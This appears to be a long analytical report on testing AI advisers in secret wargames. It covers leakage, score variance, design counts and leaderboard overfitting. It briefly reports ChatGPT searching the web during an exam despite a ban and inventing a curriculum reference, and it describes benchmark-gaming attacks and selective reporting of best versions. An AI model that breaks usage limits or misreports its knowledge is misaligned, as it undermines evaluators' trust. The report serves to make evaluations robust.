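Recordings of play alone can defeat some tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program, released by the ARC Prize Foundation, that scores 100 per cent on the foundation's public games by replaying moves that people made. Live opponents prevent such replaying in a wargame, but a record of what each team ordered and how the umpires ruled would still show a developer what those umpires reward.

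### The provider and the internet

A model's provider, the company that runs it, receives everything the organiser sends to the model. In an arithmetic test, the provider gets the questions but not the answers. But a model advising Sella's cabinet needs the rules, the scenario and the results of every turn. By the last turn, its provider has received most of the game and five rounds of the umpires' decisions.

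A provider can promise not to keep or train on this material, but the organiser can't easily check whether it has kept that promise. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the risk to its semi-private games as small, but only a very limited number of partners receive the fully private ones. The Foundation also identifies its games in public by four-character codes, because their informal names could hint at the goal or the rules. A wargame organiser could use codes too, since even the title Narrow Water suggests a strait.

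An adviser that can search the internet may find the real blockade behind the scenario, the commercial game behind the rules or an article in which the designer explains her views. Its searches may also reveal phrases from the secret briefing to a search company. Telling the adviser not to search is a weak defence, since ChatGPT searched during its MilBench examination despite a ban. Withholding tools may not be enough either. ARC-AGI-3's organisers provide none, but they acknowledge that a model could use tools on its provider's side, where they can't see them.

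Organisers also can't tell from an adviser's words alone whether it has seen secret material. Boyce and colleagues report that ChatGPT, which hadn't been given the War College's curriculum, made up a reference to it during the examination. An adviser that claims to recognise Narrow Water may be inventing that too, and one that has practised the game may never mention it.

### Which safeguards help?

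Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test material. For wargames, this means that nobody who designs the secret games should have worked on games the adviser's developers could practise on. Because the profession is so small, organisers should ask where designers trained and which games they usually adapt, as well as who employs them. They could also recruit designers from abroad, or diplomats and aid workers, with an experienced designer to make sure the game is playable. Hobby designers might help less than expected, because many professionals began with the same hobby.

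Separation within a company is harder to trust. Contractors told GAO that they keep their wargaming staff apart from the offices that deal with procurement, but officials at one military command suspected that an aerospace company might have used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. An AI company that sold advisers and designed their tests would face a similar temptation, so I think organisers should not give it both jobs.

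Access logs record who opened the rulebook and when. They are cheap and can show that a member of the adviser's development team had the file before the test. They can't record what a player told a colleague or what a designer remembers from her last project. If a log lists 100 names, it is also hard to identify the source of a leak.

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that the organiser puts in every document. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. If a model later completes the string from its first few characters, the document was almost certainly in its training data. Giving each recipient a different string can also show whose copy leaked. But the method works only on copied text, so it would miss a player's summary. A careless or dishonest developer might also delete the string, and a model can learn from a document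 without memorising the string.

Harmless differences in the story can help organisers trace leaks that spread through summaries. One group's briefing might call Orrin's main harbour Tessel and another's might call it Marrow. If an adviser then used the name Tessel in a session where its briefing contained neither name, the organisers would know which group to ask. They would have to make sure the differences didn't affect play.

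Running the adviser on a computer that the organiser controls, with no connection to the internet, protects against both the provider and unauthorised searches. The US Department of Defense already holds most of its wargames in secure facilities, so its staff would be familiar with the idea. But an offline computer doesn't protect against leaks through shared designers or doctrine, because the adviser already has that knowledge. Working offline may also mean testing a cut-down version of the product a government would buy, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the software around a model can affect its performance.

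Organisers can make up for part of the loss by installing the same fixed library of public documents, including doctrine, for every adviser. Developers would still have to agree to put their best models on someone else's computer, and some will refuse. Models from those developers could play through the provider's service, but only in games the organiser is prepared to treat as no longer secret afterwards.

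## How many distinct designs does a score need?

A secret game that hasn't leaked can still rank advisers in the wrong order if its design happens to suit one of them. Organisers could play that game hundreds of times without noticing. To find out, they have to test the same advisers on other designs, and the number of designs they need depends on how much an adviser's performance varies between them.

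### The four parts of a score

Suppose two advisers, Alder and Birch, each help many teams in two games. One is Narrow Water, and the other is the game in which four ministers and a shipping insurer bargain over the blockade. Scores run from 0 to 100. These invented averages come from so many runs that luck has evened out:

| Adviser | Narrow Water | Bargaining game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 50 | 60 |
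| Birch | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Average | 64 | 54 | 59 |

Alder's 70 in Narrow Water is 11 points above the overall average of 59. One of those points is skill, since Alder averages 60 across the two games. Five are difficulty, since Narrow Water is 5 points easier than the average game. The other 5 are the adviser-by-design interaction, which means that Alder suits Narrow Water in particular, perhaps because it tends to recommend convoys. A score from a single run would also include run noise, which comes from the dice, the players and what the opposing team happens to try.

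Alder leads by 2 points across both games, but someone who tested the advisers only in Narrow Water would see it lead by 12, even after another thousand runs.

The difficulty of the games does not distort a ranking if every adviser plays the same ones, because it raises or lowers all their scores equally. If advisers play different games, differences in difficulty can outweigh differences in skill. *AI Cartography* (2026) analysed over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that the choice of benchmark accounted for 43 to 46 per cent of the variation in scores, while the models' architecture accounted for 4 to 6 per cent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring noise for pairs of models that answer the same questions. Difficulty also matters if a ministry sets a fixed pass mark of, say, 60, because an adviser could fail by drawing hard games.

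### What more runs can and can't do

D is the number of designs, and R is the number of runs on each design. The interaction varies between designs with standard deviation s_ad, and luck varies between runs with standard deviation s_r. The square of a standard deviation is a variance, and variances of independent errors add.

Within one design, an adviser's luck differs on every run, so averaging over R runs cuts its variance to s_r²/R. The interaction doesn't average out, because the adviser and the design are the same every time. After all the runs, the adviser's average on that design still carries an error with variance

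s_ad² + s_r²/R.

Averaging over D independent designs divides the whole of this by D. When advisers play the same designs, difficulty cancels, and the error variance of an adviser's overall average, relative to the others, is

s_ad²/D + s_r²/(DR).

Extra runs increase R, which shrinks only the second term. As R grows, that term approaches zero but s_ad²/D stays the same, and only more designs can reduce it.

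*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for language models that answer each question several times. Extra answers to the same questions reduce only part of the error, and reducing the rest takes more questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the split on a programming test. Lasting differences between problems accounted for 59 to 95 per cent of the variation in single scores, depending on the model, so unlimited repetition could remove at most 41 per cent of the error variance for one model and 5 per cent for another. Those differences include difficulty, which would cancel in a comparison between models, so the figures aren't estimates of the interaction.

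### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Advisers' true skills have a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of advisers are within 5 points of the average. The standard deviation is 10 points for the interaction and 15 points for run noise. Each adviser plays every design 20 times.

With five designs, the interaction contributes 10²/5 = 20 to the error variance, and run noise contributes 15²/(5 × 20) = 2.25. The total is 22.25, which gives a standard error of about 4.7 points. That is nearly as large as the skill differences the test is supposed to detect.

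Reliability is the skill variance divided by the sum of the skill and error variances, here 25/(25 + 22.25) = 0.53. If the organisers tested the same advisers on five new designs, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.53. The last column below gives the chance that the better of two randomly chosen advisers gets the higher score, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Designs | Runs per adviser | Standard error | Reliability | Better adviser scores higher |
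|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.7 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 10 | 200 | 3.3 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 20 | 400 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 40 | 800 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 90% |

Unlimited runs of the five designs would raise the score's reliability only from 0.53 to 0.56, and with a single design it would be 0.20 even after unlimited runs.

A buyer choosing between two particular advisers needs to know how large a gap the test can detect. By convention, a test should have 80 per cent power, which means it would find a real gap four times in five while mistaking chance for a gap only one time in 20. The number of designs is then roughly

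D = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s_ad² + s_r²/R) / gap².

The formula includes the 2 because both advisers' averages contain error, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the one-in-20 and four-in-five requirements. For a gap of 5 points, D is about 70. For a gap of 10 points, it is about 18, or 20 after correcting for having to estimate the spread from so few designs. A 5-point gap is not unusual in this example, as two advisers picked at random would differ by 5 to 6 points on average.

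Comparing one adviser with no adviser requires a similar number of designs, because the unadvised teams' results also vary from design to design. They might do badly in Narrow Water without the convoy trick but do fine in the bargaining game.

The example assumes that luck has a fairly small effect, with a standard deviation of 15 points for a single run. If runs are scored only as wins or losses and the sides are evenly matched, the standard deviation is close to 50 points. With five designs and 20 runs on each, reliability would then fall to 0.36. This alone is reason enough to use a graded score, such as the share of objectives met.

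### The same mistake in psychology and medicine

Generalizability theory is a method of splitting a score into parts and working out how much each part limits what we can conclude from the score. It goes back to a 1972 book by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses it to calculate how large a benchmark has to be when a language model grades the answers.

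Psychologists learned from flawed studies that they need to treat test material as a sample. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised language researchers who tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. Their calculations accounted for variation between people but not between words. In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny described the same problem in social psychology, where an experiment may use only a few photographs. Ignoring the variation between photographs can make chance results look significant far more often than the intended one time in 20.

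An organiser who plays one wargame with 200 teams may get a solid result for that wargame. But the result doesn't justify declaring an adviser better at strategy in general, because the sample contains only one wargame.

A medical student who handles a case of chest pain well may do badly with a case of back pain, so a single long case is a poor guide to general competence. Many medical schools therefore test each student on a series of short cases, often ten to twenty, with different examiners. Wargame organisers could likewise test each adviser on many short games, but a wargame is hard to shorten to ten minutes because much of what it tests is whether an adviser can cope with the consequences of its own earlier advice.

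An organiser samples judges as well as designs. The model in *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes an error term for a judge's bias towards a particular system, and that error shrinks only with more judges, however many questions they grade. A panel of umpires that prefers one adviser's orderly prose would likewise favour that adviser in all 20 games. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar point about fixed choices such as the scoring method, whose effect researchers can reduce only by averaging over different choices. Running 20 secret games therefore doesn't reduce the bias of a language model that adjudicates all of them.

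### When twenty designs count as nine

The formula assumes that designs are independent, so an adviser doing unusually well in one does not help predict how it will do in the next. Games by the same designer will often break this assumption, because an adviser that exploits one of her habits will gain in every game that has it.

Suppose four designers write five games each. Within each designer's set, the interactions have a correlation of 0.3, and games by different designers are unrelated. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of designs by

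1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of games per designer and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the effective number of designs is 20/2.2, or about nine. In the worked example, the reliability of 20 designs would fall from 0.82 to 0.68, slightly below that of ten independent ones.

Asking the same four designers for more games helps less and less. Even if they wrote a hundred each, the effective number of games couldn't pass 4/0.3, or about 13. Ten designers writing two games each would give an effective number of about 15.

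A habit shared by all the designers is more dangerous because the results cannot reveal it. If every game rewards firmness, an adviser that always recommends firmness will score well in all of them, and analysts would mistake its advantage for skill because they have no game without the habit for comparison. Organisers could add a few games by people from outside the profession and see whether the ranking holds.

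The correlation of 0.3 is also invented, and Geva and colleagues' study of exam questions doesn't provide one we could use for wargames.

### How much do scores vary between situations?

The closest published wargame figures come from Yin and colleagues, who report one language model's win rates in 16 scenarios on the MiaoSuan platform. The model won 41 per cent of its games on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across scenarios. Both figures correct an apparent error in one printed average, which is given as 0.50 although the two results behind it average 0.45.

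Some of that spread is luck. Yin and colleagues don't say how many games each win rate is based on, but every rate is a multiple of 10 per cent, which would be consistent with ten games against each of the two opponents. If so, luck alone would produce a spread of about 9 points, leaving about 13 for real differences between scenarios. A test of this model on five scenarios drawn at random would have a standard error of about 7 points.

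The choice of opponent mattered even more. The model won 19 per cent of its games against the red demonstration opponent and 63 per cent against the blue one. It may have found one opponent harder, or one side may have had the better position in most scenarios. Either way, organisers who gave one adviser the easier side more often would raise its score even if its advice were no better.

These figures come from only one model, so they can't show how large the interaction between model and scenario is. A scenario in which the model won 5 per cent of its games might be hard for every model, which wouldn't distort a ranking, or hard for this one alone. Testing a second model on the same 16 scenarios would begin to separate these possibilities. The scenarios also share one rulebook, so the spread in results between whole designs could be quite different.

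### A standard error that answers another question

In the 2024 contest with secret social scenarios, agents scored 0.426 on average, and Smith and colleagues give a standard error of 0.005. That looks very precise for a contest with 14 scenarios, especially since the average score in one of them was close to 0.9.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. Suppose one scenario averaged about 0.9 and the other 13 all had the same score, set so that the overall mean is 0.426. This gives the smallest possible spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Dividing by the square root of 14 gives a standard error of nearly 0.04, at least seven times the published figure. The true spread must have been larger, because agents averaged above 0.5 in several scenarios.

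The published 0.005 is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty in the average agent's score if the organisers repeated the contest with the same 14 scenarios. A buyer who wants to know how an agent would handle a new situation needs the larger figure. But much of that figure comes from differences in difficulty between scenarios, so it overstates the uncertainty in a comparison between two agents that both played all 14.

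The eventual winner ranked fourth of 26 in the secret scenarios by the main rating, but anywhere from second to thirteenth by the other methods Smith and colleagues tried. The top agent by the main rating was first or second by every method. So 14 scenarios seem to have been enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but not to rank the better agents reliably.

### Nearly 30,000 games, four designs

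*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition that was part of the 2025 NeurIPS conference and is unrelated to the Marine Corps tournament with a similar name. In the competition, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games of only four designs. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, they talk and then choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Codenames is a word-association game for two teams, and Secret Mafia is a game of hidden roles and lies.

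One track combined the first three games. These are the final ratings of its top three teams among agents built on small open models:

| Team | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 |

RLGaming came first of the three in Codenames and last in the other two games. It would have won if Codenames had been the only game, but finished well behind STARS if Codenames had been left out.

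Nine ratings are enough to split the scores roughly into parts. Subtracting each team's average and each game's average leaves a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, compared with an estimated 3.4 or so for differences in skill between teams. The 5.5 includes some uncertainty in the ratings, and comparing only the best three teams out of dozens understates how much teams differ in skill. Still, the interaction between team and game is as large as anything else in the table.

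In2AI is probably a better team than STARS, but three game designs are too few to prove it. In2AI's ratings are based on 362 games, and it beat STARS on all three designs by an average of 7.4 points, but its lead ranged from 3.1 to 14.2 points. If the three designs are treated as a sample of all those the organisers might have chosen, the 95 per cent interval for In2AI's average lead runs from about −7 to 22 points.

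The competition's logs also help explain why a team's rating can change so much from one game to another. In the final stage, 38.6 per cent of Codenames games ended because someone gave an illegal clue. STARS did so in 17 of its 69 games, RLGaming in 6 and In2AI in 4. STARS's low Codenames rating probably reflects trouble following the rules as well as trouble with word association. Rule-breaking can't fully explain the ratings, because In2AI broke the rules least often and still finished behind RLGaming.

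Secret Mafia had a worse problem. Its ranking measured the wrong thing, and extra games would only have made that measurement more precise. The top-ranked small agent made errors in 4 of its 130 final games, while at least one of its opponents made an error in 129. Games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking mostly reflected surviving other agents' mistakes.

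### Fifty-seven grades from three panels

The US Army War College's oral examination of four AI systems shows how easily researchers can count the wrong units in a significance test. Boyce and colleagues tested whether the systems' average grades differed by more than chance would explain, and reported F(3, 54) = 17.90, p < 0.001. The 3 is one less than the number of systems, and the 54 should be the number of grades minus four.

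An endnote accordingly gives the number of grades as 58, but the sample sizes in the article's table add up to 57, which would make the second figure 53. Recalculating the test from the printed averages and standard deviations gives an F of about 18.9, so the discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the conclusion.

The test also treats the grades as independent, which is a bigger problem. They come from eight examiners on three panels, and each examiner graded the same performance in three categories. An examiner who liked Claude's reasoning probably liked its use of course concepts too, and examiners on the same panel heard the same answers. There are about five grades for each pairing of panel and system. If grades within a pairing had a correlation of 0.5, the 57 grades would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

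A cruder test avoids the problem by counting panels. All three gave Claude the top grades. If the four systems were equally good, the chance that the same one would come first every time would be 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. This test understates the evidence because it ignores the size of Claude's lead, which was more than half a letter grade. The evidence that Claude did best is fairly good, but weaker than the one-in-a-thousand figure implies.

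The score is also evidence about only one design, since all three panels used the same format. More panels would strengthen the evidence that Claude does well in this format, but another system might outperform Claude on a different kind of test.

### Perhaps the interaction is small

The case for many designs depends on the interaction being large compared with skill, and evidence from other AI tests suggests it may not be. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) splits the variance in AI agents' scores on several benchmarks into its sources. Differences between tasks within a benchmark account for about 33 per cent, differences between benchmarks for 26 per cent, and unexplained variation for 24 per cent. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for only about 2 per cent, and leaving out any one model hardly changes this figure.

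If wargames behaved the same way, organisers could manage with far fewer designs. This table repeats the worked example with smaller interactions and keeps everything else the same:

| Standard deviation of the interaction | Reliability with 5 designs | Designs needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.89 | about 10 |
| 5 points | 0.78 | about 23 |
| 10 points | 0.53 | about 70 |

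The interaction accounts for 2 per cent of all the variation, but most of that variation comes from tasks and benchmarks being easy or hard, which cancels out when models are compared. For a ranking, the interaction should be measured against differences in skill. The three largest sources of variance leave only about 18 per cent for everything else, including all differences between models. The interaction is small compared with that 18 per cent, but less negligible than 2 per cent sounds.

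Agent benchmarks also differ from wargames in ways that probably matter. Their tasks usually have a checkable result, and nobody is trying to make the agent fail. In a wargame, the particular umpires, opponents and objectives may each reward or punish an adviser's habits. League and Dawson's nuclear crisis, where AI players turned from caution to nuclear use once one side had an explicit objective, suggests that such effects can be large. The three teams' results in *MINDGAMES* also suggest this, but they are only a few ratings from parlour games. A wargame organiser has no good reason to assume either 2 points or 10.

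### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published any of the following for AI advisers in wargames:

- how much advisers differ in general skill
- how large the adviser-by-design interaction is
- how much results vary between runs with different human teams
- how strongly games by the same designer, or with the same umpires, resemble each other in which advisers they favour

A pilot study could begin to fill these gaps. It would need several advisers that all play the same designs, with at least two runs of each combination. With only one run each, researchers couldn't tell whether an adviser's unusual success in a game came from luck or from an interaction between the adviser and the design. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs for this reason.

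Testing four advisers on six designs, with two runs of each combination, would take 48 runs, and the estimates would still be rough. Even if luck played no part, an estimated interaction of 10 points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 7 to 16. The estimate of how much advisers differ in skill would be much less precise, because it would rest on only four advisers. An estimate of 5 points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 to 19. Several organisers would have to pool their results to get more precise estimates. This is awkward when the games are secret, but they could share the scores without sharing the rulebooks.

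Organisers can estimate the uncertainty in their own results without waiting for such a study. They can take the difference between two advisers' average scores on each design, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of designs. This gives a standard error that includes both the interaction and run noise, so they don't need to separate the two. For example, if Alder leads Birch by 12, −8, 5, 9 and −3 points in five unrelated games, its average lead is 3 points and the standard error is about 3.7. Because the lead is smaller than its standard error, Alder wouldn't be a safe choice even if each of those five figures came from a thousand runs.

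## How often can the same secret game be used?

A secret game becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, even if nobody leaks it, because every score a developer receives reveals a little about the game. A developer who keeps adjusting her adviser in response to scores can end up fitting it to games she has never seen. Machine learning researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

### How scores shape an adviser

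Suppose an organiser tests advisers on eight secret games and tells developers only the average score. One developer's first version scores 58. She makes its advice bolder, the score falls to 55, and she drops the change. She then makes it recommend convoys more often, the score rises to 62, and she keeps that change. After twenty rounds, her adviser has most of the habits that happened to raise the score in those eight games, even though she still doesn't know that one game's combat table favours convoys.

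Some of these habits will help in other games too, while others suit only these eight. The score counts both as skill.

### The best of twenty

With the invented figures from the earlier worked example, an adviser's average score on eight designs has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will look about 7 points better than it is (1.87 × 3.7).

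Retesting the winner on the same eight games would do little to reveal the mistake. Most of the error comes from the adviser-by-design interaction, so the winner would still look about 6 points better than it is. On eight new games, this false advantage would disappear on average.

Versions of one adviser usually resemble each other, and this makes the effect smaller. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), because a developer can select only on what differs between versions. Even identical copies differ a little, since each gets its own dice and players. This table shows how many points too good the best version looks, on average:

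| Versions submitted | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image-recognition models of the time were so similar that their test sets could be reused more than theory suggested. A developer who tries very different versions of an adviser loses some of this protection against overuse.

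A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of many products has a similar problem, even if each company submits only once. If skill has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 20 companies' advisers would score about 12 points above the average on eight designs, and roughly 4 of those points would come from luck or a good fit with the games.

### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to limit what each score reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the secret data. It needs a second set of data that the developer can use freely. For a strategic adviser, that would be a set of practice games, and the procedure would run like this:

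1. The organiser chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as five corrections.
2. The developer submits a version, and the algorithm compares its average score on the practice games with its average on the secret games.
3. If the two averages are within the threshold, the algorithm returns the practice score, which the developer could have worked out herself.
4. If they are further apart, the algorithm returns the secret score with some random noise added, and uses up one correction.
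5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds a little noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out its exact value. She learns almost nothing about the secret games unless her adviser has overfitted to the practice games, and even then she sees only a number with noise added.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no program could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a program. Her program appeared to be over 63 per cent accurate on the holdout set. When she had to check her attributes through Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried some information, she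 could still find a good program with Thresholdout.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for public competitions, which doesn't need practice data. The organiser reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far:

1. The organiser chooses a step, such as 5 points.
2. The developer submits a version, and the organiser scores it privately.
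3. If the score beats the last reported score by more than the step, the organiser reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the last reported score.

For example, if four versions score 58, 61, 67 and 69, the developer receives 60, 60, 65 and 65. She can't tell that the second version scored slightly higher than the first, so she can't build on a difference that may be due to chance.

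Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps the lists that get more than half right, and takes a majority vote on each question. Making the combined list requires no knowledge of the subject, but on a test with 4,000 hidden answers, an ordinary leaderboard rated it much better than chance. The Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. It also did little harm to honest competitors, only slightly changing the order of the top ten when applied to 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating contest.

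The Ladder limits what a developer can learn for her next version, but it doesn't remove luck from the winner's score. If a version scores 7 points too high and that is enough to clear the step, the organiser reports the inflated score. The winner still needs a final test on games that weren't used to choose it.

### Do these methods work with a dozen games?

Neither algorithm can give a useful guarantee with so few games. For an organiser to be 95 per cent confident that Thresholdout's answers on 20 versions will all be within 10 points of the truth, the formula that Dwork and colleagues give would require over a million independent games, even with a budget of one correction. The formula is very conservative, and they used looser settings in their own experiment, but they still had 10,000 holdout examples.

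The Ladder's error bound is proportional to the cube root of ln(*k*)/*n* when a developer submits *k* versions to a test with *n* items. For 20 submissions and 12 games, this cube root is 0.63, or 63 points on a 100-point scale, before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. Blum and Hardt also proved that every reporting method has a worst-case error that shrinks only as the test grows, so a better reporting rule can't substitute for more games.

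Thresholdout has two further problems when used with wargames. A single game out of 12 can move the average by up to 8 points, so noise strong enough to hide any one game's influence would also hide most differences between advisers. The budget of corrections could also run out quickly. Different people should design the practice and secret games to prevent leaks, but the secret games might then be harder, and the gap between the two averages would use up corrections even when an adviser had not overfitted.

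The Ladder can still serve as a rule of thumb. One variant automatically sets the step at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. With 12 games and the same invented figures, the step for two independent versions is about 4 points, and a version that is no better would exceed it about one time in six. Requiring two standard errors would cut this to about one in 40, but the organiser would then ignore most improvements smaller than 9 points.

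Secret games can be reused more often if the organiser reports only pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues describe a second algorithm, SparseValidate, that answers each question with a single yes or no. Suppose an organiser tells a developer only whether each version passed, and stops testing after the first pass. Every answer before then is "fail", so the developer could have planned every version in advance. The answers therefore can't help her fit the next version to the games, however few games there are.

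Repeated attempts can still produce a pass by luck. If an inadequate version has a one-in-20 chance of passing, the chance that at least one attempt will pass is 14 per cent over three independent attempts and 64 per cent over 20. With eight games, the organiser would have to raise the pass mark by about 2 points for three attempts, or 4 points for 20, to keep the overall chance at one in 20. More good advisers would also fail at the higher mark, which is a reason to allow only a few attempts.

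### Does it happen in practice?

The largest study of repeated testing found much less overfitting than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. During a competition, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, but Kaggle picks the winner using secret scores on another part. If entrants had overfitted to the first part, they should have done worse on the second.

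Each competition had at least 1,000 entries, yet the two scores usually agreed closely. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning any more reliable.

Blum and Hardt had already offered the explanation that competitors who respond only to clear improvements behave as if they were using the Ladder. More recent evidence is a little less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a model's best settings and found a related problem in about 40 per cent of them.

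The Kaggle result doesn't transfer easily to wargames, because most of the competitions had thousands of test examples, far more than a set of 12 games. Some of the exceptions had only a few hundred, which Roelofs and colleagues called very small. In one, the part entrants could see had 400 examples and the final part had 100.

Chatbot Arena is a worrying case. The website rates AI models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

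To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Luck alone could produce that difference, which was well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

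The study's simulations are less useful because their reported results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The researchers also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the study doesn't show how much Meta gained. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard.

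Kaggle scores the chosen entry on fresh data, which removes the lucky part of its score, whereas a company on Chatbot Arena could publish the same score that had led it to choose that version. An organiser of secret games who publishes each developer's best result would repeat Chatbot Arena's mistake with far less data.

### What newer studies add

Reuse is a more pressing problem now that research agents can submit versions much faster than people can. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested this with Claude-based agents that built machine learning models for eight datasets. When the agents received only yes-or-no answers from a Ladder, their best models showed real, measurable improvement over earlier ones. Giving the same agents access to the validation data could make them overfit. These results support pass-fail reporting, but they come from datasets rather than games.

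Giving developers more detailed feedback reduces how many times a test can be reused. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows why. If an organiser uses the Ladder with one total score, the developer learns something new only when a submission sets a record. If the organiser instead reports separately on fuel deliveries, lost ships and whether Sella stayed out of war, a submission can be the best on one score or offer a new compromise between two others, so the developer learns from many more submissions.

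Allouah and Duchi attacked four sets of language model tests by submitting thousands of programs that chose at random between two models for each question, then combining the programs that did well according to the feedback. When the feedback covered each task separately, the combined program finished first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95 per cent of trials. This happened in 49 per cent of trials when the feedback showed only new records in a single total score. Developers don't normally behave like this, and the two researchers don't establish how often the problem arises in ordinary work. But a ministry has little to lose by withholding the separate scores until testing is over.

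*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) gives a reason to change the games from time to time. It tested GEPA, a program that automatically improves AI agents, on a set of computer tasks. GEPA made strong gains on the first tasks, but when the researchers added new ones, its earlier changes helped little or even did harm. An organiser who kept using only the first tasks would have seen the gains but missed this problem.

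### Limits on submissions

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena limit each company to testing three versions at a time and publish every score, with no withdrawals. Three is also a sensible limit for a secret wargame. If the versions are independent, it would reduce the expected exaggeration from 7 points to about 3. But the limit should apply for as long as a game is used, because a company testing three new versions every month would reach 20 within seven months.

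Organisers should count submissions from a company, its contractors and its subsidiaries together, because a company that entered under five names would get five streams of feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds.

These limits make it harder for honest developers to find out why a version failed. Organisers can give them old games to practise on and explain failures in those games in detail, while saying almost nothing about the games still in use.

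### Rotation and retirement

The organisers of the ARC Prize use their semi-private puzzles for interim scores and the fully private ones for the final result. Chollet and colleagues report 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025, so the semi-private puzzles were used heavily.

A wargame organiser with a dozen games could use eight for interim scores and keep four for a single final score. In the invented example, the standard error would be about 5.3 points for four games and 3.7 for eight. But after a developer has chosen the version that scored best on those eight games out of 20 independent versions, its score is typically wrong by about 7 points, nearly always in her favour. The four fresh games are then the better guide, unless the versions are so similar that their errors correlate above about 0.6.

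Once organisers have used the final games to choose a winner, they can move them into the interim set and write new final games. They should retire a game if its rulebook leaks or if too many people have played it. A game can also be known to one company but still secret from another, since a model that runs on its developer's computers exposes the game mainly to that developer. Organisers could therefore get more use out of each game by recording which companies' models have played it.

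Exposing even part of a test's data can help a model score higher. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Publishing retired games would let outsiders look for errors, but it would also give developers practice material, so different designers should create the replacements.

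### Comparing scores from different years

When organisers replace a game, scores can change because the new one is easier or harder. Image-recognition researchers met this problem when they built new versions of two famous test sets. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on one and 11 to 14 per cent on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences in the images and little of it to overfitting.

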